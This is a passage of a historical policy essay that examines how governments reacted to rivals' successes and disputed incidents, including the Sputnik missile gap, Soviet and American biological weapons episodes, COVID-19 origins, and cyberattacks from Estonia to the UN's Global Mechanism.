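| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by most agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Forecast by the Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
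| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Many people gained from the higher estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles. Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the claim to Eisenhower, but an official inquiry found nothing to support it. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Khrushchev also gained at first. In February 1959 he boasted that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs.

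The army and navy gave the lowest and most accurate estimates, but they also had a reason to play down the threat, since they competed with the Air Force for money. Interests alone therefore do not explain who was right. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the scare but that Soviet successes in missiles and space caused it. The agency was defending its own record, but the argument is plausible. Sputnik made the figure of 500 believable, although it came from an old assumption.

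The estimates were hard to correct because analysts had to prove that missiles did not exist. Some Air Force officers argued that the Soviets had hidden them in barns and monasteries. American U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of hopes for arms control and Soviet complaints. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

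In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still put the number at about 50. According to the estimate, which the US State Department has published, the first Soviet ICBM, the type of rocket that had launched Sputnik, was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a handful and wait for a better model.

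By then the United States was ahead. Accurate intelligence ended the scare, but the country kept building until 1967 under programmes that the scare had helped to justify.

### What was new after Sputnik

Much of the American response built on projects or proposals that already existed.

| Area | Before October 1957 | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Atlas had top priority from 1955; work on the submarine-launched Polaris began in 1956 | The Pentagon approved the Minuteman ICBM in early 1958, and the navy brought Polaris forward by more than two years, to 1960 |
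| Spy satellites | The Air Force had a development programme | Eisenhower approved Corona in February 1958 |
| Military research | The services ran competing projects | The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened in February 1958 with about $520 million |
| Civilian space | A government agency for aeronautics had existed since 1915 | It became the core of NASA, which opened on 1 October 1958 |
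| Education | Congress had debated federal aid for years | The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years |

Eisenhower kept total national defence spending under control. It rose from about $45 billion in fiscal 1957 to $49 billion in 1959, then fell to $48 billion in 1960. This growth was well below the 10 percent a year that Wallace associated with an arms race. The United States raced in particular programmes, above all missiles and space.

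Sputnik led to the creation of NASA, an agency that could run a Moon programme, but it took another Soviet success and a different president to start Apollo. Eisenhower had declined to pay for a Moon landing. Kennedy proposed one in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and five weeks after an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. NASA's annual spending then rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, more than 4 percent of the federal budget. Apollo cost about $25 billion in total.

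### Restraint in the same ten years

The clearest restraint to come from Sputnik was that countries accepted satellites flying overhead, though nobody had negotiated this. The Soviet Union had flown Sputnik over other countries without asking, so it was in a weak position to object when American satellites did the same. It still objected to spy satellites at the United Nations, but dropped its demand for a ban in 1963, after it had begun using spy satellites of its own.

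The pause in nuclear testing that began in late 1958 was due more to fear of fallout, which had grown since Castle Bravo, than to Sputnik, but Sputnik contributed indirectly. In November 1957 Eisenhower set up a committee of scientists in the White House under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Until then he had heard about testing mainly from officials and weapons scientists who wanted it to continue. Killian's committee told him that a ban could serve American interests and that other countries could detect most violations. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a worldwide detection network. A second meeting, on preventing surprise attacks, ended that December without agreement.

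Proposals to control space weapons appeared almost immediately. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles Says U.S. Ready to Talk With Russia on Missile Control* (1957) reported the secretary of state's offer of talks four days after the launch. Two years later, the United States and Britain welcomed a Soviet proposal for a United Nations conference on space science, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Outer Space Talks*. But the first such conference did not meet until 1968.

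The Outer Space Treaty took effect in October 1967, ten years after Sputnik. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, building military bases on the Moon or claiming territory there. The superpowers gave up little by accepting these limits, because a bomb in orbit would have been harder to control and aim than one on a missile. The treaty does not restrict spy satellites or missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets. The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit, and the American government concluded that this did not break the treaty.

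Sputnik made such a treaty necessary, since there had been nothing in orbit to regulate before. There is less reason to think the shock made governments willing to sign, because the treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, the test ban and a 1963 United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. By then governments had also seen a common danger in space. In July 1962 Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test about 250 miles up, damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.

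### A rival's success and a shared failure

After a shared failure such as Chernobyl, each government can see a harm that it would like everyone to avoid. A rival's success shows instead that the technology is attainable and that someone else is closer to it, but gives no sign that having it would hurt its owner. The country that is behind will not want to freeze its disadvantage, and the leader has little reason to stop. The first Soviet atomic test had a similar effect on Truman in 1949, as Gagarin's flight did on Kennedy. When people called the release of an AI model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 a "Sputnik moment", they usually meant that the United States should speed up.

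Sputnik drew attention to the difference between the United States and the Soviet Union, and most of the American argument was about which side had more missiles. The launch could instead have been taken as a warning of a common danger, because missiles that crossed the world in half an hour threatened both countries. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told the National Security Council that diplomats were beginning to realise that the capacity for mutual annihilation was unchanged.

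The race that followed Sputnik paid for schools and science, which some people would say made it worth having. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes how a Senate clerk suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances. One of its sponsors, Carl Elliott, had entered Congress in 1949 hoping to create federal scholarships, so Sputnik gave an older proposal a better chance of passing. A US Senate history reposted on Time.Graphics says the number of college students rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970 and credits the act's loans for many of them, though the post-war baby boom was also reaching college age. Coulson (2011), in *A Teaching Moment on Sputnik*, argues that pupils' achievement fell after the act, though the act may not have caused the fall. Even if the benefits were large, they came from competing in a field where competition did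 little harm, so they are no evidence that a rival's success leads to limits on dangerous technology.

Spy satellites are a better counterexample. The 1972 arms agreements depended on them, because they let each side count the other's missile launchers without sending inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had long refused to accept. Sputnik had set the precedent for overflight and helped speed up Corona, an American spy satellite program. But the United States built Corona to find Soviet missiles, and its pictures also helped the Air Force choose targets. The two governments used satellites to verify a limit only after another decade, once the Soviet force had caught up with the American one. Even then, they set no limit on warheads, which satellites could not count.

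## Does it matter if nobody can prove what happened? Biological incidents

Biological incidents are much harder to confirm than Sputnik's orbit, which anyone with a suitable radio could check. People may fall ill days after exposure, the same disease may occur naturally nearby, and the best evidence is often inside a laboratory run by the government under suspicion.

| Incident | First official account | Later findings | How others read it |
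|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway, 1968 | The US Army denied that its nerve agent was responsible | An internal Army report blamed the nerve agent | Mainly as a scandal within the United States |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet officials blamed tainted meat | Anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory | The United States suspected a treaty violation |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | The sender was unknown | The FBI blamed an American biodefence scientist | Some American officials first suspected Iraq or al-Qaeda |
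| COVID-19, from 2019 | Chinese officials pointed to a food market in Wuhan | No agreed answer | American and Chinese officials blamed each other's countries |

Dugway involved a chemical weapon, but it belongs with the others because it contributed to the review that ended the American biological weapons programme.

### Dugway and Nixon's decision

In March 1968 an aircraft sprayed nerve agent in a test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and sheep on nearby ranches began to die, between 3,000 and 7,000 of them depending on the account. The Army denied responsibility, noting that the sheep lacked some of the usual symptoms. Ranchers said the denial kept them from treating their animals, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024). Smithsonian Magazine reports that the Army nevertheless paid $376,685 to the rancher who owned 90 percent of the affected sheep. An internal Army report called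 the evidence that the nerve agent was responsible "incontrovertible", but the public learned of the report only when the Salt Lake Tribune obtained a copy 30 years after the test.

The political response came well before any proof of what had happened to the sheep. In February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, happened to see a television documentary about the incident and began to press the Army for answers. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was already controversial. That spring the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, and the White House ordered one in May. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. It would keep its chemical weapons but would not use lethal ones first.

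Axios credits the outcry over the sheep with prompting this decision. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology (*Biological warfare*) doubts it, because the agent at Dugway was chemical. He thinks American planners were more worried that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" and so offset the American nuclear arsenal. Dugway can still help explain why the weapons review took place, since it covered both chemical and biological weapons, but it does not explain the result. If anger about the sheep had decided the matter, Nixon would have given up nerve agents, but he kept them. The armed forces wanted gas to retaliate in kind and saw much less use for germ weapons.

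The renunciation also revived a British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the United States had opposed in 1967 and 1968, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and possessing the weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own weapons, so it had very little to lose from the treaty even if others cheated.

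### What Soviet officials believed

The Soviet Union did cheat, on a very large scale. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a much larger programme to between 1969 and 1971. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, and much of it operated behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian enterprise that answered to the defence ministry. The Soviet Union was preparing to build the largest germ weapons programme in the world while the United States was destroying its stocks.

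Soviet officials appeared not to believe Nixon. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained about the "superficiality" of the visit, perhaps because the conversion had hardly begun. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that they had all attended KGB briefings where officers said the Americans were still developing germ weapons, having closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

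American intelligence helped to spread that story by using a double agent in Soviet military intelligence to pass on false reports of a secret American germ programme (Garthoff, 2000, *Polyakov's Run*). The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time the reports arrived. If Zilinskas has the dates right, the deception came too late to cause the original decision, but it may have removed some doubts. The deception was reckless because the United States had recently asked the world to trust its promise.

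Ordinary publications could mislead as well. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas points out that such an article in the Soviet Union would almost always have meant the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American one.

Other evidence suggests that the disbelief was convenient. Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended, but military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for the armed forces. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted funds to rebuild Soviet biology after decades of political interference. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may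 never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed considered him the programme's most influential promoter. Generals also saw possible uses for the weapons against China and expected they could keep the work secret.

The records of the decision are still classified, and Zilinskas's witnesses were too junior to have seen them. Many scientists may well have believed the KGB while some of their superiors knew it was wrong. Either way, the unilateral American renunciation, carried out in front of American and foreign reporters, did not lead Moscow to restrain itself. Inspections might have made the story about American universities harder to maintain, but they would also have exposed the Soviet programme.

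### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after workers removed an exhaust filter and failed to replace it. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Witnesses put the dead at about 105. The true number may never be known, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell local health authorities what had happened, although doctors might have saved more lives if they had known.

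Reports reached the West within months. In March 1980, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention were meeting in Geneva to review it, the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation and made its suspicions public. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which was somewhat plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region. In an article called "A Germ of Lying", quoted by the National Security Archive, the Soviet news agency TASS accused Washington of "spurring up the arms race". Relations were already very bad because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan three months earlier.

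The treaty gave neither government a good way to establish what had happened. The spores at Sverdlovsk came down on Soviet territory, so the evidence stayed there, whereas fallout abroad later revealed the Chernobyl accident. Scientists abroad disagreed about the cause. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the American government to give up germ weapons in 1969, for years thought the tainted meat explanation was plausible.

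In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that the Kremlin still rebuffed American and British protests and kept up the deception. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty.

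That year Meselson took a team to the city to interview survivors and the families of the dead. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat would not have produced that pattern. Meselson called it "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

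The Soviet lie damaged trust beyond this case. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Meselson and other scientists argued that much of the supposed evidence from Southeast Asia was bee droppings. After Sverdlovsk, though, Soviet denials had very little credibility. American spending on biological defence rose several-fold during the 1980s.

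Yet the United States did not leave the treaty or start making germ weapons again, even though its main suspicion was correct. This was probably because Nixon's reasons for giving up the weapons had never depended on Soviet honesty. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and a new American programme would have encouraged other countries to start their own.

Inspection came closest to working after the Cold War. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its biological facilities, but the Russian military kept its institutes closed and the arrangement collapsed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

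### The anthrax letters

Negotiators had spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. On 25 July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat and might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters came within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, and their wording suggested an Islamist author, so many officials and journalists suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The United States had already rejected verification before the letters were sent, and they did not change its mind. In December, while the letters were still under investigation, it tried to end the protocol talks.

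By February 2003, evidence was accumulating that the anthrax in the letters had come from an American source. Secretary of State Colin Powell still cited the letters that month in his speech to the Security Council about Iraq, holding up a small vial to show how little anthrax it had taken to close the Senate. He did not say that Iraq had sent them, but he used them to make Iraq's supposed anthrax stocks seem more frightening. The United States invaded the following month and found no such stocks.

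The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the FBI's case, which it closed in 2010. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found the laboratory evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion that the anthrax came from a flask in Ivins's care, but said the science alone could not prove it. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory.

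Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose quickly despite uncertainty about the sender, from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. The National Institutes of Health spent about $50 million on biodefence research in fiscal 2001 and more than $1.5 billion a year by fiscal 2004. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted five laboratories of the highest safety level before the 2001 attacks and 15 in 2007, including at least one still being planned. At the next level down, the number of laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No agency was responsible for knowing how many of these high-safety laboratories the country had in total.

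This growth was far above the 10 percent a year that Wallace associated with an arms race, but nobody has shown that a rival's spending grew alongside it. It was a build-up against terrorists and possible state attackers. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the build-up also increased the number of people who could do what he had done.

### Protection that outsiders cannot check

Supporters of biodefence say it need not threaten anyone. A stock of vaccine cannot kill an enemy, and a well-protected population is a less tempting target. Much of the spending also helps fight natural disease. For example, a federal agency set up in 2006 to develop medical defences against attacks and epidemics later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines.

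Critics reply that outsiders cannot easily tell defensive research from preparation for an attack, as Britain and France had found between the world wars. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, so the difficulty remained. Even a vaccine could serve either purpose, since an attacker would want to protect its own soldiers first.

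On 4 September 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters, the New York Times reported that the American government had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant made from commercially available equipment. Officials said that the work was legal and that they needed to understand what an enemy could do. Some arms control experts answered that Washington would have accused any other country that did the same of breaking the treaty.

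The objection is much weaker against hospitals, disease surveillance and openly published vaccine research than against secret work on how an enemy might attack. Openness also helps, but only up to a point. Since 1987, members of the convention have been asked to send one another yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not, and no inspector checks those that are sent. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) notes that no biological weapons treaty yet has mandatory verification, and that secrecy about past programmes still leads to speculation.

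Russian officials have made use of this uncertainty. CISSM records a new round of Russian accusations in 2013, some about Georgia, where the United States had paid for a public health laboratory. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. United Nations officials said they knew of no such weapons programme.

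The accusations can also serve as an excuse for weapons programmes. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future, and his defence minister promised to work on weapons based on new principles. Zilinskas reports that some Russian commentators defended the plan by claiming that the United States was already developing such weapons. This shows how easily people could cite American biodefence to justify a Russian programme, though it does not prove that American biodefence caused one.

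### COVID-19

The first known COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Many early patients had links to a market that sold live animals, but Wuhan also has a major coronavirus research laboratory. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information the group had requested. By early 2025 three American intelligence agencies (the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA) favoured a laboratory accident, the last two with low confidence, while others leaned towards a natural origin.

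Officials started blaming each other long before anyone knew this much. In March 2020 a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". Australia asked for an independent inquiry that April, and China soon restricted imports of Australian barley, beef and wine. *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) describes Russian and Chinese disinformation about the pandemic as a continuation of Soviet methods. Reuters found in 2024 that the American military had also run a secret social media campaign in the Philippines to discredit China's vaccine, at a time when few Filipinos could get any other.

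Governments also competed to produce vaccines. The United States committed more than $10 billion to its own programme, and Russia approved a vaccine, named Sputnik V, in August 2020 before completing large trials. The race saved a great many lives because several effective vaccines were ready within about a year. Governments were much worse at sharing them. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and India, a major producer, halted most exports in 2021 when its own epidemic worsened. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft prepared for a meeting of world leaders that September, expresses deep concern about the unequal access and warns that the world is still insufficiently prepared.

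Countries did respond with an agreement. The WHO records that its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. China supported it, but the United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving the WHO, took no part in the final talks. The agreement covers prevention, surveillance and access to medicines. It doesn't let the WHO enter a laboratory or investigate an outbreak without the government's consent, so it would not settle another dispute like the one over Wuhan.

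The Pandemic Agreement is not in force either. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing both samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. They missed the original deadline of May 2026. In September they were still negotiating which germs the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November they said they aimed to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 pandemic began (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

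### Uncertainty or rivalry?

Uncertainty about the cause does not seem to explain why governments were suspicious, because better evidence would not always have reassured them. Soviet officials remained dismissive even after they visited the former American weapons buildings. At Sverdlovsk, better evidence would have made the Americans more suspicious, since the laboratory really was breaking the treaty.

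The American response to the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that relations between the governments mattered more than the strength of the evidence. In 1980 the United States had only fragmentary reports about Sverdlovsk, but it publicly accused the Soviet Union at a time of hostility over Afghanistan. By 1990 it had detailed testimony from a defector about a far larger violation, but the American and British governments complained in private, largely because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while he was ending the Cold War.

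Rivals can also make accusations when no incident has occurred. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union and its allies accused the United States of spreading disease. CISSM cites Soviet Central Committee documents from 1953 that describe how the charges were fabricated. Proof that the charges were false would not have changed the minds of officials who already knew it, though it might have persuaded other governments.

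Still, uncertainty made it easier for rivals to accuse each other. American and Chinese officials could each blame the other's country for COVID-19 because nobody could refute them, whereas no government could plausibly have blamed Sweden for Chernobyl. Rivalry also helps create uncertainty. The KGB took the hospital records from Sverdlovsk partly to keep a military secret from the West, and Meselson's team could visit the city only after the Cold War had ended.

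The influenza epidemic of 1977 spread from China and the Soviet Union and killed about 700,000 people worldwide. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so many virologists now think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, though nobody has proved this. The United States had as much reason to be suspicious as it had over Sverdlovsk two years later, but the epidemic caused no comparable quarrel. Washington was then working towards full diplomatic relations with China, and Western scientists needed both countries to keep sharing virus samples.

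## Can the same attacks produce both rules and a build-up? Cyberattacks since 2007

Cyberattacks can be as hard to trace as an outbreak of disease, but they happen much more often, so governments have had many chances to respond. Since 2007 they have agreed at the United Nations on how states should behave in one another's computer networks, while also building military units to break into those networks.

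### Estonia and the Pentagon

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and riots broke out. For about three weeks, attackers overloaded the websites of ministries, banks and news organisations with traffic. Most of the traffic was of Russian-language origin, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Hybrid threats 2007 cyber attacks Estonia*, but Russia denied involvement and refused to help the Estonian investigation. *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia* notes that, more than six months later, no group had claimed responsibility. The attackers mostly hit public websites and email and did little lasting damage.

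Estonia responded defensively. The government adopted a strategy for protecting essential computer systems, and Hybrid CoE's *Cyber deterrence* credits the country with avoiding serious harm in later attacks that badly affected others. In May 2008 Estonia and six other countries founded a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which NATO accredited that October. The idea for the centre predated the attacks. CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, the centre's own account, says Estonia proposed it in 2004 and a NATO commander approved the concept in 2006, and calls the attacks a "wake-up call" to other countries. The centre trains people to defend networks. It also brought together the lawyers who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

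The second shock came in the autumn of 2008, when a malicious program spread through American military networks on flash drives. The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove it. General Kevin Chilton, whose command helped defend the networks, asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer after more than a month. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later blamed a foreign intelligence agency. But *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that officers who had worked on the clean-up were not sure any government was behind it. A security company had rated an earlier version of the program a very low risk.

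In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which both defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries. Lynn linked the new command to the breach, but Shachtman reports that Pentagon leaders were already considering it and that the clean-up made them move faster. According to Warner's *US Cyber Command’s First Decade*, the military had set up a joint unit to defend its networks in 1998 and had separate units for defence and attack by 2004. Gates merged the two. The breach accelerated existing plans, as Sputnik had with the American missile programmes, even though nobody had proved that a rival was responsible for the breach.

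### Stuxnet and Iran's response

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (Craig and Valeriano, 2016) cites an estimate that it destroyed 984 of them, about a fifth of the plant's total. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had suffered an attack, but other governments could also see Stuxnet as a rival's success, because it showed that code could destroy industrial equipment.

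Iran said little at first. In March 2012 its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, created a council to control all internet and cyber policy. That August, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company of an American partner. Attacks on American banks followed. In January 2013 an American general, William Shelton, told reporters that "the Natanz situation generated a reaction by them" and that he would add 1,000 people to his cyber force.

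Published budgets also rose quickly. US Cyber Command's budget grew from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, adjusted for inflation, while total American defence spending fell. Iran's cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015. Both increases are far above Wallace's 10 percent threshold, and Craig and Valeriano conclude that the two countries were in an arms race.

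The percentages overstate the evidence for that conclusion. A new organisation grows fast in percentage terms because it starts from almost nothing. Much of Cyber Command's growth went towards a force of 133 teams and 6,187 posts, which the Pentagon approved in late 2012 for work worldwide, and Russia and China were larger concerns than Iran. The Iranian figures are also doubtful, since Congress was told at a hearing in 2012 that Iran had invested more than $1 billion in its cyber forces. Craig and Valeriano accept that they cannot show that either country's spending caused the other's. The sequence of events is better evidence than the budgets. Iran reorganised and attacked after Stuxnet, and American officials then cited Iran's new abilities when they asked for more money.

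### How an American tool harmed British hospitals

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and for years used it to spy on foreign computers instead of telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers somehow obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

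On 12 May a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. Hospitals and doctors in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost run to several billion dollars. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

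NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military officers, targeted Ukraine by hiding the malware in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It also used the NSA's tool and spread far beyond Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

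Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Code is harder to contain than missiles, though, because a thief can copy it endlessly and the owner may not notice the theft. This tool also worked only while the flaw remained unpatched. American and British computers had the same flaw, so the NSA had to leave its own country's networks exposed to keep its access to foreign ones.

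The United States did not give up such tools. Former officials told The Washington Post that this one had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. Hospitals and companies bore the losses, not the agency that made the decision, and the US government could reasonably blame the governments that had launched the attacks. Giving up American tools would not have removed Russian or North Korean ones. In November 2017 the White House published its procedure for deciding which flaws to report to manufacturers, but officials could still keep some flaws secret.

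### "Defend forward"

American policy then moved towards more attacks on foreign networks. In late 2012 President Obama had told officials to take "the least action necessary" against cyber threats and to prefer defence and law enforcement. The Department of Defense's 2015 strategy, according to War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward*, only required the military to "be prepared" to defend the country. The department's *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary* (2018) committed American forces to "defend forward", which meant stopping malicious activity at its source, even when it fell below the level of armed conflict. The 2018 strategy focused on China and Russia.

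The change was smaller than it sounded. Buchanan, in *Implications Defending Forward New Pentagon Cyber Strategy*, agrees that the policy freed Cyber Command to do more outside American networks, but says the idea was not nearly as new as some analysts thought. WannaCry and NotPetya were not the main cause of the policy. A Department of Defense official told Congress that it was a response to rivals' "long-term, coordinated campaigns". Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led Cyber Command, had warned about Russian and Chinese intrusions in 2015, and Russian interference in the 2016 election had added to the pressure. The two 2017 attacks were very expensive, and people who already wanted the policy could cite them as examples.

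The policy's supporters argue that waiting had failed because threats of retaliation had not stopped a steady stream of smaller attacks. But the policy worsens a security dilemma, since a government that finds American operators inside its networks can't easily tell whether they have come to stop an attack or to prepare one. In the same document, the Pentagon also promised to support the United Nations' voluntary rules for cyberspace.

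### The rules

The most important of those rules date from July 2015, when experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. States should also not knowingly let others use their territory for attacks, and should help a country whose infrastructure is under attack if it asks.

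The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. That same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack, but Russia denied responsibility. The norm against attacking infrastructure also has a gap, because it covers only attacks that violate a state's obligations under international law.

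The next group of experts could not agree on that point. The United States wanted their report to affirm that the law of war and the right of self-defence apply to cyber operations. Cuba publicly objected that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly shared its view. The talks collapsed in June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry and four days before NotPetya. WannaCry had harmed all the main powers, including Russia and China, and the experts had a text from 2015 to build on, but they still could not settle the dispute about when one state may use force against another.

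Governments kept talking and reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed by consensus to replace their temporary groups with the Global Mechanism. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, published by interface, describes it as the first permanent forum for these talks, open to all 193 member states. The forum's first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

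The forum adopted an agenda at its first full session, from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, lists ransomware, threats to undersea cables and the use of AI to find software flaws among delegates' main concerns. Delegates also argued over whether governments could bar outside organisations from attending. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again called for legally binding agreements. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first working-group meetings for 7 to 11 December.

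The new forum has not resolved the legal dispute of 2017. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns on internet policy, warned that the forum's consensus rule could cause paralysis if it lets any one state block a decision. A more practical result of the UN talks is a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, which is an incident channel like the Cold War hotline.

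### Why governments have not banned the tools

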